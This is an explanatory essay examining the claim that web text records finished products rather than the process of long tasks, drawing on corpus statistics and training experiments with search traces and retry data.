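# The argument that web text records finished work and not the process of long tasks

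## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, first learn from a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. They mastered exams well before they could complete projects that take several days. One explanation is the text they learn from. The web is full of finished products, such as published papers, essays, model answers and code that a project has accepted. It has far fewer process records, which show work in the order it was done, including failed attempts, feedback and changes of plan. According to this argument, a model that learns mostly from finished products learns what good work looks like but gets little practice at producing it.

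Many people who build AI systems for long projects accept some form of this explanation. It combines several claims, some better supported than others, and refuting its strong form would take different evidence from refuting its mild form.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and, at every position, gives a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the token that does come next slightly more probable. Training lowers the average, over all positions *t*, of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*.

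When a model trains on a published proof, it has to predict each next symbol of the version the author chose to print. A lemma that the author tried and then abandoned doesn't appear in that version, so the correct prediction is never "this isn't working, go back".

Developers now train language models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents every stage, and the figures here are for the largest model. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens, in sequences of about 8,000, and the result is a base model. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully. During this stage the team also widens the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once,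 from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The new data include long documents, reasoning, code and trajectories. A trajectory is the full ordered record of an agent's actions and what it observed after each one. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking actions such as running code and reading the results.

Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. Part of this is further training to predict text, using demonstrations of good behaviour. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a setting such as a search engine or a sealed-off computer, a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning the training text comes from the model's own attempts, so it matters much less what people have written down.

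Pretraining has also changed, so an argument about web text fits older pretraining better than the current kind. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining text are synthetic, most of them generated by other language models, and web text made up only 36.8 per cent of the mix from which the team derived its final recipe.

### In distribution and out of distribution

A task is in distribution for a model when it resembles the training data closely enough that one can expect the model to do well. Otherwise it is out of distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes pretraining data as a mixture, *P* = α₁*P*₁ + α₂*P*₂ + …, in which each *P*ⱼ is a source, such as forum posts or source code, and each weight αⱼ is its share. Users then apply the model to a different distribution, *Q*. For language models, *Q* includes the prompt, the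 format and the scoring rule as well as the subject. A model can look robust because a test resembles its pretraining data, and still fail once the goal or the way of interacting changes. For example, an exam question about why a program crashes has the same subject as a live session spent finding the cause, but the two tasks differ in almost every other way.

According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), broad training limits the drop in performance outside the training distribution, but this protection can fail abruptly when the shift is severe, as with a move to a different language or to very specialised jargon.

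It is hard to say what is "out of distribution" for a model trained on a large part of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a toy case because of this problem. It trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then puts typos into a varying share of the words, so that the typos are known to be new to the model. No such clean control exists for the big commercial models. Calling long tasks out of distribution because models fail at them, and then using that label to explain the failure, would be circular. The argument therefore needs evidence about the text that does not rest on the model's scores.

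### The premises

An exam-length task is a self-contained problem that a skilled person finishes in minutes to a few hours, with an answer that somebody can check. A long task takes a skilled person a day or more and depends on decisions and facts from earlier in the work. It calls for state-tracking (keeping an accurate account of what has happened, what is true now and what remains) and for backtracking (giving up a line of work that has failed and returning to an earlier point to try another). With these terms in place the argument runs:

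1. Language models become good at what their training text contains.
2. The web contains a great many short problems together with their working and answers.
3. The web seldom shows how people did long work.
4. So exam-length tasks are in distribution for a model that learned from the web, and long tasks are out of distribution.
5. So skill at long tasks must come from somewhere other than web text.

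Premise 1 has decent support. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated how strongly individual documents, from a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens, influenced a model's answers. A document that influenced the working on one mathematical question tended to influence the working on others of the same type, but factual questions showed no such pattern. The paper concludes that models apply procedures from documents that contain similar reasoning. But a general description of a procedure can serve as well as an example of somebody using it, and code appeared among the documents that influenced mathematical answers far more often than its share of the corpus would predict. A model might therefore learn something about long tasks from a debugging manual, even though the manual doesn't record anyone doing one. Premise 4 follows only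 if what models learn from such documents helps little with long tasks.

Premise 2 is broadly right, but developers generate a good part of the supply of problems themselves. The K2 Team gathered about 250 million distinct mathematics problems, over 80 per cent of them generated by programs. It lacked a comparable stock of programming problems, so it used a language model to write 259 million. *IdeaTrail* (2026), by contrast, contains only 1,170 trajectories for scientific research, which it attributes to the cost of generating and checking long runs. The web's lack of records of long work may therefore matter less than the cost of producing them.

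Premise 3 is a factual claim about the web that can be tested by counting. Premise 5 is more open to objection, because long work consists of short steps, and a model that is good at each step might also be good at the whole. Defenders of the argument deny this. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a project on training agents for software engineering, lists the separate skills (finding the right file, reading it, editing, running the tests) and argues that an agent must also learn to join them in a loop, where the result of each step informs the next. Premise 5 depends on whether a model has to see that loop in its training text or can assemble it from the parts.

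### From mental arithmetic to whole repositories

An early version of the argument concerned much smaller tasks. In *Galactica*, which introduced a language model for science from Meta AI, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) explain why a model should not simply copy the step-by-step reasoning it finds online. People do some steps in their heads and leave them off the page, because writing everything down would make answers long and tedious, so written text has "missing data". For example, someone averaging 43, 29, 51 and 13 might write 136 ÷ 4 = 34 and never mention the running totals, 72 and 123. To fill these gaps, Taylor and colleagues put fuller working between a pair of special markers, taking some of it from online problem collections and generating some with programs.

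This is in tension with premise 2. The problems in *Galactica* are exam-length, the kind for which the web is now considered rich in worked solutions, but the complaint in 2022 was that even those solutions left out steps. Models became good at these problems anyway, with help from data that developers built for the purpose.

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to all writing, arguing that reasoning is implicit in almost any text, such as in the unstated steps of a proof or in what one speaker assumes about another. Its method has a model write a short private thought after each token of ordinary web text, and reinforces the thoughts that help the model predict the text that follows. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed final outcome of a longer thought process, and has a model write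 out the thinking that might lie behind each passage. The term "compressed" has since been used more loosely. The K2 Team also writes about decompressing the web, but this includes adding questions about how many times the letter "g" occurs in a document.

In 2026 the argument moved from single passages to whole projects. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software repository (the complete set of files that make up a program) as the end state of a process, with no record of the planning, debugging and revision. The paper says that training on it asks models "to memorize the destination without showing them the map", and uses this to explain why models that write good short snippets struggle with large systems. The daVinci-Dev team calls the same problem a distribution mismatch, because a code change on the web shows which files a developer edited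 but not how the developer found them or how test results shaped the later versions.

ByteDance's Seed research group makes a similar point in *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks on which agents can work for at least 12 hours each. The group argues that raw data omits the trial and error and the response to feedback through which experts reach results, while models usually solve short tasks from memory. The three groups agree on the problem but propose different solutions. Zeng and colleagues would rewrite the data for continued pretraining, the daVinci-Dev team would add trajectories in mid-training, and ByteDance Seed looks to what agents learn while working on tasks, after training has ended.

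### Missing steps, missing length, missing feedback

These writers run together three gaps that deserve separate names.

*Missing steps* are the reasoning and failed attempts that the author left out. Examples include the lost running totals in *Galactica* and the developer's thinking behind a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a software project together with the discussion of them. The K2 Team remarks that pull requests preserve a repository's history in detail but lack the reasoning behind each change.

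*Missing length* means that few records of work span days or millions of tokens. daVinci-Dev discarded every sample longer than 32,000 tokens and still kept over 90 per cent of its Python pull requests. It had already excluded pull requests that changed more than five Python files, so this figure somewhat overstates how rare long records are. For comparison, the recorded human effort on an EdgeBench task averages 57.2 hours. Training practice adds to the problem, because with pretraining sequences of 8,000 tokens, even a complete record of a month's work would reach the model in pieces, unless developers saved it for a later stage.

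*Missing feedback* is the absence of any record of the result of each action. daVinci-Dev represents an agent's work as a sequence in which the agent picks an action *a*ₜ based on the problem and everything that has happened so far, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, such as a file's contents, an error message or a failed test. Ordinary text preserves some of the actions but hardly any of the observations. Because observations depend on the agent's actions, its mistakes can lead to situations that no author has written about.

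A real document can have some of these gaps without the others. A forum answer with full working shows the steps but is short. The change history of an old software project covers years of work but contains almost no reasoning. A saved command-line session includes every error message but none of the user's thoughts.

Missing steps, length and feedback also call for different repairs. A language model can guess at missing steps by working backwards from the finished product, as Zeng and colleagues have it do for code, but hindsight distorts the guess. *IdeaTrail*, which also starts from finished research, acknowledges that its trajectories may be tidier than real research and may show too little of the exploration that led nowhere. This is a serious limitation, since failed attempts are half of what is missing. Missing length looks easier to supply. The K2 Team replays successive pull requests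 from one repository as a single session, which reaches hundreds of thousands of tokens. But if the tenth request has little to do with the second, the session is not a long task in the sense above. Feedback is the hardest to guess. The daVinci-Dev team collects it by running agents on real software with real tests, because in its view nobody can reconstruct such responses afterwards.

### A strong version and a weak one

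In the strong version of the argument, no amount of web text would teach a model to do long tasks. In the weak version, web text does teach this skill, but inefficiently, so a developer needs far more web text than process records to reach the same level. Much of the rhetoric suggests the strong version, but most of the careful statements support only the weak one. Ruan and colleagues say explicitly that their concern is efficiency, and they point out that people learn a great deal from the same compressed text by working out what the author must have been thinking.

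Zelikman and colleagues also concede that, in principle, added reasoning gives no advantage over an optimal language model, one that already predicts text as well as possible. To predict the next line of a finished proof perfectly, a model would have to reproduce the effect of the omitted steps somehow. No real model reaches this ideal. Even if one did, it would overcome only the problem of missing steps, not missing feedback, because finished text leaves out events such as failed tests and predicting that text perfectly would not supply them.

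The clearest evidence against the strong version would be a base model that had no trajectories in its training text but still completed some long tasks, given only a prompt and the software that lets it act. The K2 Team publishes checkpoints from every stage of training, so outsiders could try this on a model fresh from pretraining. The test would be imperfect, because the team included synthetic texts on planning and reasoning in the pretraining data. Less direct evidence would be a large improvement from a very small amount of process data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports gains on 12 benchmarks from 2,852 trajectories. It is hard to believe that so few examples taught the whole skill from nothing, and they may have drawn out an ability the model already had. But the result counts against the strong version only if the starting model had not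 already seen agent data in mid-training, and many recent models have.

The weak version of the argument, the claim of inefficiency, would be in doubt if raw code and reconstructed trajectories prepared a model equally well for long tasks, token for token. Zeng and colleagues have the right sort of design for testing this. They continued the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, held 88 per cent of the data fixed, and filled the remaining 12 per cent with either raw code from 300,000 repositories or trajectories that a language model had reconstructed from the same code. They report an advantage for the reconstructed trajectories, though on tests much shorter than a day's work.

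Both versions could also be wrong, since both assume that the cause lies in the text. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance at every step of making a mistake it doesn't recover from. Its chance of getting through 500 steps is then below 1 per cent, while it would get through a ten-step exam question about nine times in ten. That alone would make models succeed at exams before projects, whatever the web contains. Someone who believes the argument can fairly reply that finished products never show how to recover from mistakes. If so, models that see mistakes and corrections in training should recover from their own mistakes more often.

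## What web text records about how work gets done

The third premise, that the web seldom shows how people did long work, depends on a habit of leaving out the process that is much older than the web. The biologist Peter Medawar (1964) made the classic complaint about this habit in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”* (Howitt and Wilson, 2014) dates the talk to 1963. Sources probably differ on the year because the BBC (1964) listed a second broadcast for 4 January 1964.

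Medawar argued that the scientific paper misrepresents the thinking behind the work, even when its facts are right. Its author presents the introduction, methods, results and discussion in that order, as if they had collected the results with no expectations and only then wondered what they meant. He argued that real research starts from a guess about the outcome, which scientists use to decide which experiments to run and which observations count. He wanted the discussion to come first. That would restore some of the missing steps, especially the hypothesis, but an author could follow his advice exactly and still leave out every experiment that failed.

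Machine learning papers often leave out details needed to reproduce the work, although Medawar accepted the methods section as "OK". In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) used PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce published research. Experts had broken 23 papers from a leading machine learning conference into 8,921 separate requirements for reproducing them. Liu and colleagues judged that the text of the papers fully specified only 45.4 per cent of these requirements, and 37.3 per cent of those that involve writing code. They checked only the papers, so published code may fill some of the gaps.

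Unreported failures are harder to measure because there is no record to count. One proxy is Liu and colleagues' analysis of 24,008 runs by 21 AI models on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, using public data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Failed runs accounted for 90.2 per cent of the money spent and 59.2 per cent of the tokens, so the share of work that goes into failures depends heavily on the unit. The data also describe AI agents, some of them weak, rather than human laboratories. They make it plausible that a record of successes omits much of the work, but they don't show what share of human research goes unpublished.

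Liu and colleagues gave agents a fuller record of research than the usual paper and code. It contained the paper's claims, more detailed specifications, code, raw results and a tree of the failed attempts that are usually left out. Success at reproducing experiments rose from 57.4 to 64.4 per cent, though the more detailed specifications may account for that. On five open-ended tasks, where the agents had to improve on earlier results, the record of failures sped up progress, but it could also hold a capable agent back by keeping it close to what earlier runs had tried.

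### What one pull request keeps and loses

Software should be the hardest case for the claim that web text records finished work and not the process, since programmers save their work in stages and discuss it in public. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, they do much of this through pull requests. The K2 Team prints a typical one, number 33 in the repository of a game called Union-Hack-2024. It is titled "Fix: qol" and changes eight files in six commits (saved steps). In one file, the call "lvup_check" gains the argument "sounds". The pull request fixes some of the game's behaviour and adds sound effects. The project accepted it.

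A full record of this kind also holds the earlier contents of the changed files, the comments and reviews, and notices from the automated checks that run after a developer uploads code. Set against the steps of ordinary software work, what survives looks like this:

| Step | What a pull request keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | Title, description and any linked issue (a bug report or request) | Misreadings that the developer corrected before writing code |
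| Finding the right files | The files that changed | Searches, and files opened and set aside |
| Reading | The contents of those files before the change | Which parts the developer read, and what else they consulted |
| Editing | The saved changes, in order | Edits undone between saves, and usually the reasons |
| Testing | New tests, and notices from automated checks | Test runs and error messages on the developer's own machine |
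| Revising | Review comments and later commits | How a failed test changed the plan |

Somebody must have run the Union-Hack game, noticed what was wrong and tried the sounds, but the printed record shows none of this. The K2 Team had a language model label each pull request by the kind of reasoning it took, and the model found too little evidence to choose a label for this one.

Model developers who turn pull requests into training text have to guess at the steps that led to the finished change. The daVinci-Dev team identifies the "relevant" files by looking at which ones the final change touched, so the reconstructed search never includes a wrong file. Commit messages are little help, since many consist of a word such as "fix" or "update". The recorded starting point can also be wrong. The K2 Team found that in about 15 per cent of pull requests the listed base version differs from the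 one the programmer worked from, because the project had changed in the meantime.

Pull requests are not scarce, however. daVinci-Dev estimates that about 300 million exist across roughly a billion public repositories, though at least seven in ten repositories have none. Its own 10 million or so examples, which include the full contents of the changed files, average about 6,900 tokens. At that length, 300 million pull requests would come to around 2 trillion tokens. That is an upper limit on the usable text, because fewer than half of the Python pull requests collected for daVinci-Dev passed its filters.

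Such totals are a poor measure of how much process the text records. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), which describes a mid-training recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that 12.1 million pull requests yield between 200 billion and 2 trillion tokens, depending on how much of the surrounding code is included. Most of the larger figure is therefore code that already existed when the developer started work.

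### Where people do write down the process

Some web text records the process of work as well as the finished product. In a support forum, somebody describes a fault, tries the suggested command, pastes in the error message and tries something else. The thread shows the steps and feedback that a manual leaves out. Bug trackers do the same over months, and software projects' mailing lists preserve arguments over designs that were later dropped. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, with editors' notes on what they changed. A computational notebook stores code next to the output it produced, although its author may tidy it before publishing.

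Language models are trained on some of this material. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, comments on GitHub issues and pull requests, and chat logs going back to 2004 from the community around Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The K2 Team's web collection includes Stack Exchange, the Ubuntu logs, and the discussion site Hacker News.

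But preparing the text for training can damage the record. *The Common Pile* puts the accepted answer to a Stack Exchange question first and orders the others by votes, so the solution may appear before the attempts that preceded it. The GitHub comments appear as first posted, without later edits. This usefully preserves mistakes that writers later edited out, but it loses anything they edited in, such as "solved, it was the driver". The Ubuntu logs are the least damaged because they cover all the discussion in the channels, though several conversations usually run at once and people often leave without reporting whether the advice worked.

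Filtering web text for quality may remove more of the record of how work gets done. The K2 Team scored its web documents with three automatic classifiers and built training subsets from the higher tiers. One classifier rewards educational value, and another is named after a forum for simple explanations. A thread in which nothing works until the fortieth message would probably score poorly on both, though this is a guess and not a measured result.

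The K2 Team holds that web text rarely shows planning under constraints, weighing alternatives, reasoning from evidence to a conclusion or explaining a concept to a novice. The last claim is hard to believe, given that the team picks its pages partly by their resemblance to simple explanations. The other claims are more plausible, but they are based on impression rather than a count.

Corpus compositions give a rough sense of proportion. In the mix from which the K2 Team derived its pretraining recipe, forums and chat logs have to share the web portion, a little over a third of the tokens, with several large crawls and with synthetic text made from web pages, which presumably supply most of it. The NVIDIA mid-training mix separates its categories more usefully:

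| Source in the mix of Singhal and colleagues | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Pull requests and linked issues | 40.8% |
| Whole code repositories | 20.0% |
| Replayed pretraining text | 20.0% |
| Agent runs | 10.0% |
| Long documents | 5.0% |
| Edit histories | 3.0% |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% |

Singhal and colleagues assembled this mix to supply what pretraining lacks. Only the agent runs and the logs, together 11.2 per cent of it, consist largely of text showing how a computer responded to something. The logs are a poor substitute for a record of a working session. At least 30 per cent of the logs come from supercomputers and at least 12 per cent from automated software builds. A supercomputer's log lists the machine's faults but usually not what someone tried in order to fix them.

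### How long the documents are

The K2 Team counted 6.754 trillion tokens in 7.751 billion web documents, which works out to an average of 871 tokens per document, or perhaps 650 words of English. Better pages are only slightly longer than average. The top quality tier averages 1,034 tokens, the next 1,188 and the bottom tier 435. The same calculation gives averages for pull requests and for recorded agent runs on coding tasks.

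| Text | Total tokens | Number | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents (K2 Team) | 6.754 trillion | 7.751 billion | 871 |
| Pull requests with changed files (daVinci-Dev) | 68.6 billion | about 10 million | about 6,900 |
| Agent runs on coding tasks (K2 Team) | 70 billion | 2.3 million | about 30,400 |
| Agent runs on coding tasks (daVinci-Dev) | 3.1 billion | about 74,000 | about 41,900 |

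An ordinary agent run is as long as 35 average web documents. One of the K2 Team's chained pull-request sessions, at 300,000 tokens, would be as long as about 344. An agent that read and wrote a million tokens would produce a record as long as about 1,150 documents.

The K2 collection also includes Project Gutenberg books, court opinions and patents, many far longer than the 871-token average, but these are finished products too. Records of the work process tend to be short. Singhal and colleagues rebuilt the histories of individual code files from 6,550 repositories, including each file's starting state, every change in order and its final state. The median history has three commits and the longest has 59. The median document in that part of their data is about 6,000 tokens, so the recorded history of a typical file fits inside one 8,000-token pretraining sequence.

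Most of the agent runs in these collections aren't long tasks either. In an early snapshot of 859,176 runs, Singhal and colleagues found that 17 per cent had a single model turn and fewer than 2 per cent had more than 100. daVinci-Dev excluded runs above 128,000 tokens, so its average understates how long agents' runs are. Both collections are reasonable for training coding agents on today's tests, but even text made to fill the gap has fewer examples of longer tasks.

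Training data loses some long records of work because of how developers process web text. People spread long work across many web pages, such as a year of posts about building a boat or 200 successive pull requests in one project. The K2 pipeline treats each document separately and assigns it at random to one of many partitions, which it then shuffles, so the March and April posts end up far apart. Random order is sensible for ordinary pretraining, but it breaks up the most common form in which the web records work that takes months. Singhal and colleagues add that long software records, which don't fit into pretraining sequences, are also too plentiful for the brief long-context stage that usually follows.

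### Exam problems and their working

Exam questions do appear in the training text, sometimes word for word. The K2 Team searched its data for near-exact copies of questions from the tests on which it reports results, found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and removed those documents. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, accounted for 117,227 of the matches, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, for 5,218. Each question found in a document counts as one match, so a page that reprints a hundred questions counts a hundred times.

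Contaminated documents were rare, at most 0.026 per cent of any dataset, and many came from synthetic or instruction-style data instead of ordinary web pages. The scan would also miss paraphrased or translated questions. It found no matches for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or for the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Yet the largest K2 model scored 84.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond at the end of mid-training. Unless the scan missed many paraphrases, seeing plenty of similar questions was enough for the model to reach that score without seeing the test questions themselves.

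*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues, uses influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a given answer would change if one training document counted for slightly more. Per unit of information in the answer, individual documents usually had much less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and the set of influential documents was less specific. A fact has to come from particular documents, while many texts can each contribute a little to learning a method. Ruis and colleagues conclude that training data may not need to cover every case, and that varied, high-quality demonstrations of procedure could work better.

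This is good news for exams, because the web and the developers together supply many such demonstrations. It is less encouraging for long tasks. If a model learns a procedure from many similar documents that each contribute a little, it has little to learn from when few people write the procedure out in full, unless shorter procedures can substitute. The study looked at questions with short workings, so it does not settle whether they can.

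Developers have since increased the share of exam-style text in pretraining data. Nearly 17 per cent of the K2 pretraining corpus consists of problems solved with explicit reasoning, written by other models. The web portion is becoming more exam-like too. About three quarters of what the K2 Team kept from one family of public web datasets is synthetic, consisting of rephrased pages, translations and question-and-answer pairs that the datasets' creators generated from web documents.

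The K2 Team has also tried to add planning, with 290 million synthetic texts about risks, timelines and budgets that average about 3,100 tokens. A plan of that length is another finished product, because it doesn't show anyone carrying it out and finding in week two that the budget was wrong.

Another K2 dataset illustrates how hard it is to elicit mistakes with exam problems. To show a solver responding to feedback, the team had one language model tutor another through hard mathematics problems, and kept 8.1 million dialogues. The team chose problems with long solutions so that there would be something to correct. In a sample of each configuration, the tutor accepted the student's first attempt in roughly 50 to 80 per cent of dialogues, and the median dialogue had a single student turn. Giving the tutor less time to think produced more back-and-forth, but the team did not check whether the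 student made real mistakes or the tutor failed to recognise correct answers.

### Transcripts that agents leave behind

People who work through AI agents now leave a new kind of process record. Liu and colleagues point out that when a researcher spends weeks with a coding agent, the instructions, intermediate results and abandoned ideas already exist as text. Earlier attempts to preserve failures, such as journals of negative results and registered reports (study plans that a journal reviews before the results are in), required extra work from researchers and gave them little reward for it. Saving a session takes almost no extra work, but the record tends to stay on the researcher's own computer because no established format exists for publishing it with the paper.

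There is no good count of the transcripts that people have posted publicly. One set, which was released with the SWE-smith project and which daVinci-Dev used for comparison, has 110 million tokens and was generated mostly by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The K2 Team's annotated web text has about 61,000 times as many tokens. There are other public sets, and the K2 Team took about a quarter of the agent runs for its later training stages from outside its own pipelines. Developers hold the larger collections. NVIDIA's mix uses more than a million runs containing 30 million tool calls, and the company has since expanded its collection from about 39 billion tokens to 90 billion.

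Transcripts of this kind include the steps and feedback that pull requests lack, but they record how models work, and a model's false starts may differ from a person's. Some failures are also missing. Singhal and colleagues removed about 1 per cent of their early snapshot, mostly runs that never finished or that repeated the same action until they failed. The daVinci-Dev team trained on runs that ended with failing tests, which made up about three quarters of its 74,000 runs, but showed the model the successful runs three times as often.

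## Experiments that leave mistakes in the training data

Failed attempts are rare in counts of web text. Testing whether a model would do better if they were common requires comparing two models whose training differs only in whether the text includes mistakes. Several research groups have done this with small models and artificial puzzles, because a program can generate as many mistakes and corrections as they need. The puzzles are short and nothing outside the model responds to its moves, so the experiments provide evidence about the effect of leaving out steps, but almost none about the effect of leaving out long tasks or feedback.

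### A number game with its dead ends written out

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a number game named after a television show. The player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a few starting numbers, using each exactly once. With four starting numbers, the first move has 24 options (six pairs times four operations), the second has 12 and the last has 4, which makes 1,152 possible sequences. A fifth number raises the total to 46,080.

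*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a smaller game in the same written format, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. The solver follows one line of play to its end before trying another. It skips any position whose numbers have a sum more than 10 away from the target, which rules out 3 × 10 = 30.

| Line | Numbers in hand | What the solver writes |
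|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10 |
| 2 | 3, 10 | 3 + 10 = 13, no solution |
| 3 | 3, 10 | 10 − 3 = 7, no solution |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 (back at the start) | 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 5 + 6 = 11, no solution |
| 6 | 5, 6 | 6 − 5 = 1, no solution |
| 7 | 2, 3, 5 (back at the start) | 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5 |
| 8 | 5, 5 | 5 + 5 = 10, target reached |

Lines 7 and 8 are the finished product. They leave out the trap of 2 × 5 = 10, which reaches the target without using the 3. Real traces are much longer. Gandhi and colleagues print one with four starting numbers in which the solver lists 30 intermediate positions before it finds a solution, while the clean solution passes through two.

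Gandhi and colleagues ran twelve simple solvers on 500,000 games and kept every search, including the 43 per cent that failed. They trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on these searches, and an identical model on 500,000 correct solutions without any searching. On new games, the model trained on searches solved 51.27 per cent and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73 per cent. The abstract's "25 per cent" increase is in percentage points, so accuracy roughly doubled. The search model did better despite having seen only about 285,000 solved games, compared with the other model's 500,000. It still did slightly worse than the average of the solvers it learned from, though unlike them it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the position itself.

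The team then trained the search model further, using its own successful searches in one version and reinforcement learning in another, which added 5 or 6 points. The improved models also solved about 36 per cent of 10,000 training games on which the original search had failed, but another of the twelve solvers could solve some of those games. The models solved about 4 per cent of 10,000 games that none of the twelve could solve, which is the better measure of how far they went beyond their examples.

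Finished solutions also proved useful. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) started from a model trained on messy searches. Where one of its searches went wrong, they replaced a wrong branch with the correct next step and let the model continue. Training on the repaired searches raised accuracy by 13 points, and adding reinforcement learning brought the gain to 20. They had considered starting each search with part of the correct path, but the model assigned such text a low probability, and they feared that training on it would damage the model's ability to search.

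### Arithmetic with false starts

Gandhi and colleagues trained both models for the same number of steps, but a search is much longer than a solution, so the search model was also trained on more text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this difference by training every model on the same number of tokens. A model whose training data contained mistakes was therefore trained on fewer problems.

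Their problems resemble primary-school word problems, but a program writes them. Each one describes a set of quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio, and some quantities depend on others. The arithmetic is easy and wraps around at 23, so 17 + 13 = 7. The hard part is doing the steps in the right order, and the most common error is starting to calculate a quantity before finding the ones it depends on.

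To make "retry" data, the program deliberately inserts errors into solutions. At the start of a sentence, with a set probability, it names a quantity that the solver can't calculate yet, then adds a marker meaning "go back". In one printed example, the solution begins to define the number of school daypacks, stops, and defines the number of messenger backpacks first, because the number of daypacks depends on it.

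Ye and colleagues trained a small model on problems of up to 15 operations and tested it on longer ones. Here are the results with a 50 per cent chance of a false start at each sentence:

| Operations needed | Trained on clean solutions | Trained on retry data |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 98.3% |
| 21 | 88.4% | 96.8% |
| 22 | 84.5% | 95.8% |
| 23 | 77.7% | 93.6% |

At the familiar length the mistakes hardly matter, and their value grows as the problems get longer. This bears on the rival explanation that long tasks are hard only because small errors accumulate. If the clean model had a fixed chance of error at each operation, its score at 15 operations would imply about 98.6 per cent at 23. It scored 77.7, so each step must have become riskier on problems longer than any it had trained on. (Longer problems also offer more quantities to choose from, which may be part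 of the reason.)

When training ignored the erroneous words, accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose to about 95 per cent, though across all the tests this made little difference. Models trained on text with errors still made few of them. With a 20 per cent chance of false starts in the training data, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct continuation was still the most likely one at each step.

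Detecting an error was easier than fixing it. A small add-on that read the clean model's internal state could predict with 99 per cent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. Ye and colleagues made the model rewrite a sentence whenever the add-on detected an error, but accuracy at 23 operations rose only from 78 to 80 per cent. A perfect detector would have helped much more, so the small gain is partly due to the add-on's false alarms and misses. But rewriting a sentence at random also doesn't identify the correct step.

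Retry data also worked better when the model saw it from the start of pretraining. The team took a model that had trained on clean solutions and fine-tuned it on retry data with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. With a 20 per cent rate of false starts, the best of these models reached about 79 per cent at 23 operations, against 91.6 per cent for a model that had trained on such data from the start. Retraining all the parameters, using as many tokens as the original pretraining, gave 88.3 per cent. The team concludes that corrections belong in pretraining. If this holds for large models, a gap in pretraining text can be filled later, but doing so takes a lot of compute.

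The mistakes don't have to be real. In another version the program used the opening of a random later sentence from the correct solution as the false start, without checking whether it was an error. At a 20 per cent rate, accuracy was 91.0 per cent, almost as good as with genuine errors, but at a 50 per cent rate it fell to 61.1 per cent, well below the clean model. The method suits these problems because a step moved forward from later in the solution is usually premature. There is no reason to expect the same of an essay or a legal argument.

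### When clean solutions win

The comparison in *Stream of Search* favours the search model in that its answer can run to 4,096 tokens, while the clean model writes one short solution and stops. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, asked what happens if the clean model uses as much computing as the search model to make many separate attempts, and a program picks out any that is correct.

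Qin and colleagues used Countdown with four numbers and hard Sudoku, in which each row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit once. Their models were even smaller, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The clean model trained on the same solver traces, cut down to the correct path. They dropped the games that the solver had failed to solve, so both models trained on the same number of solutions.

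They measured computation in arithmetic operations. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so this part of the computation grows with *T*(*T* + 1)/2, where *T* is the length of the text. One search of 4,096 tokens needs about 8.4 million comparisons, and sixteen answers of 256 tokens need about 0.5 million. The rest of the computation depends only on the total number of tokens. By their formula, the single long search takes roughly 40 per cent more operations in total for the Countdown model.

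With equal compute, the clean model solved more Countdown puzzles than the search model at every budget, while the search model solved more Sudoku puzzles. Each test set had only 200 puzzles, so gaps of a few points mean little. At the largest budget, the search model solved 102 of the 200 Countdown puzzles (51 per cent), almost exactly the figure in *Stream of Search*. This replicates the earlier result, but doesn't show that search is the best use of compute.

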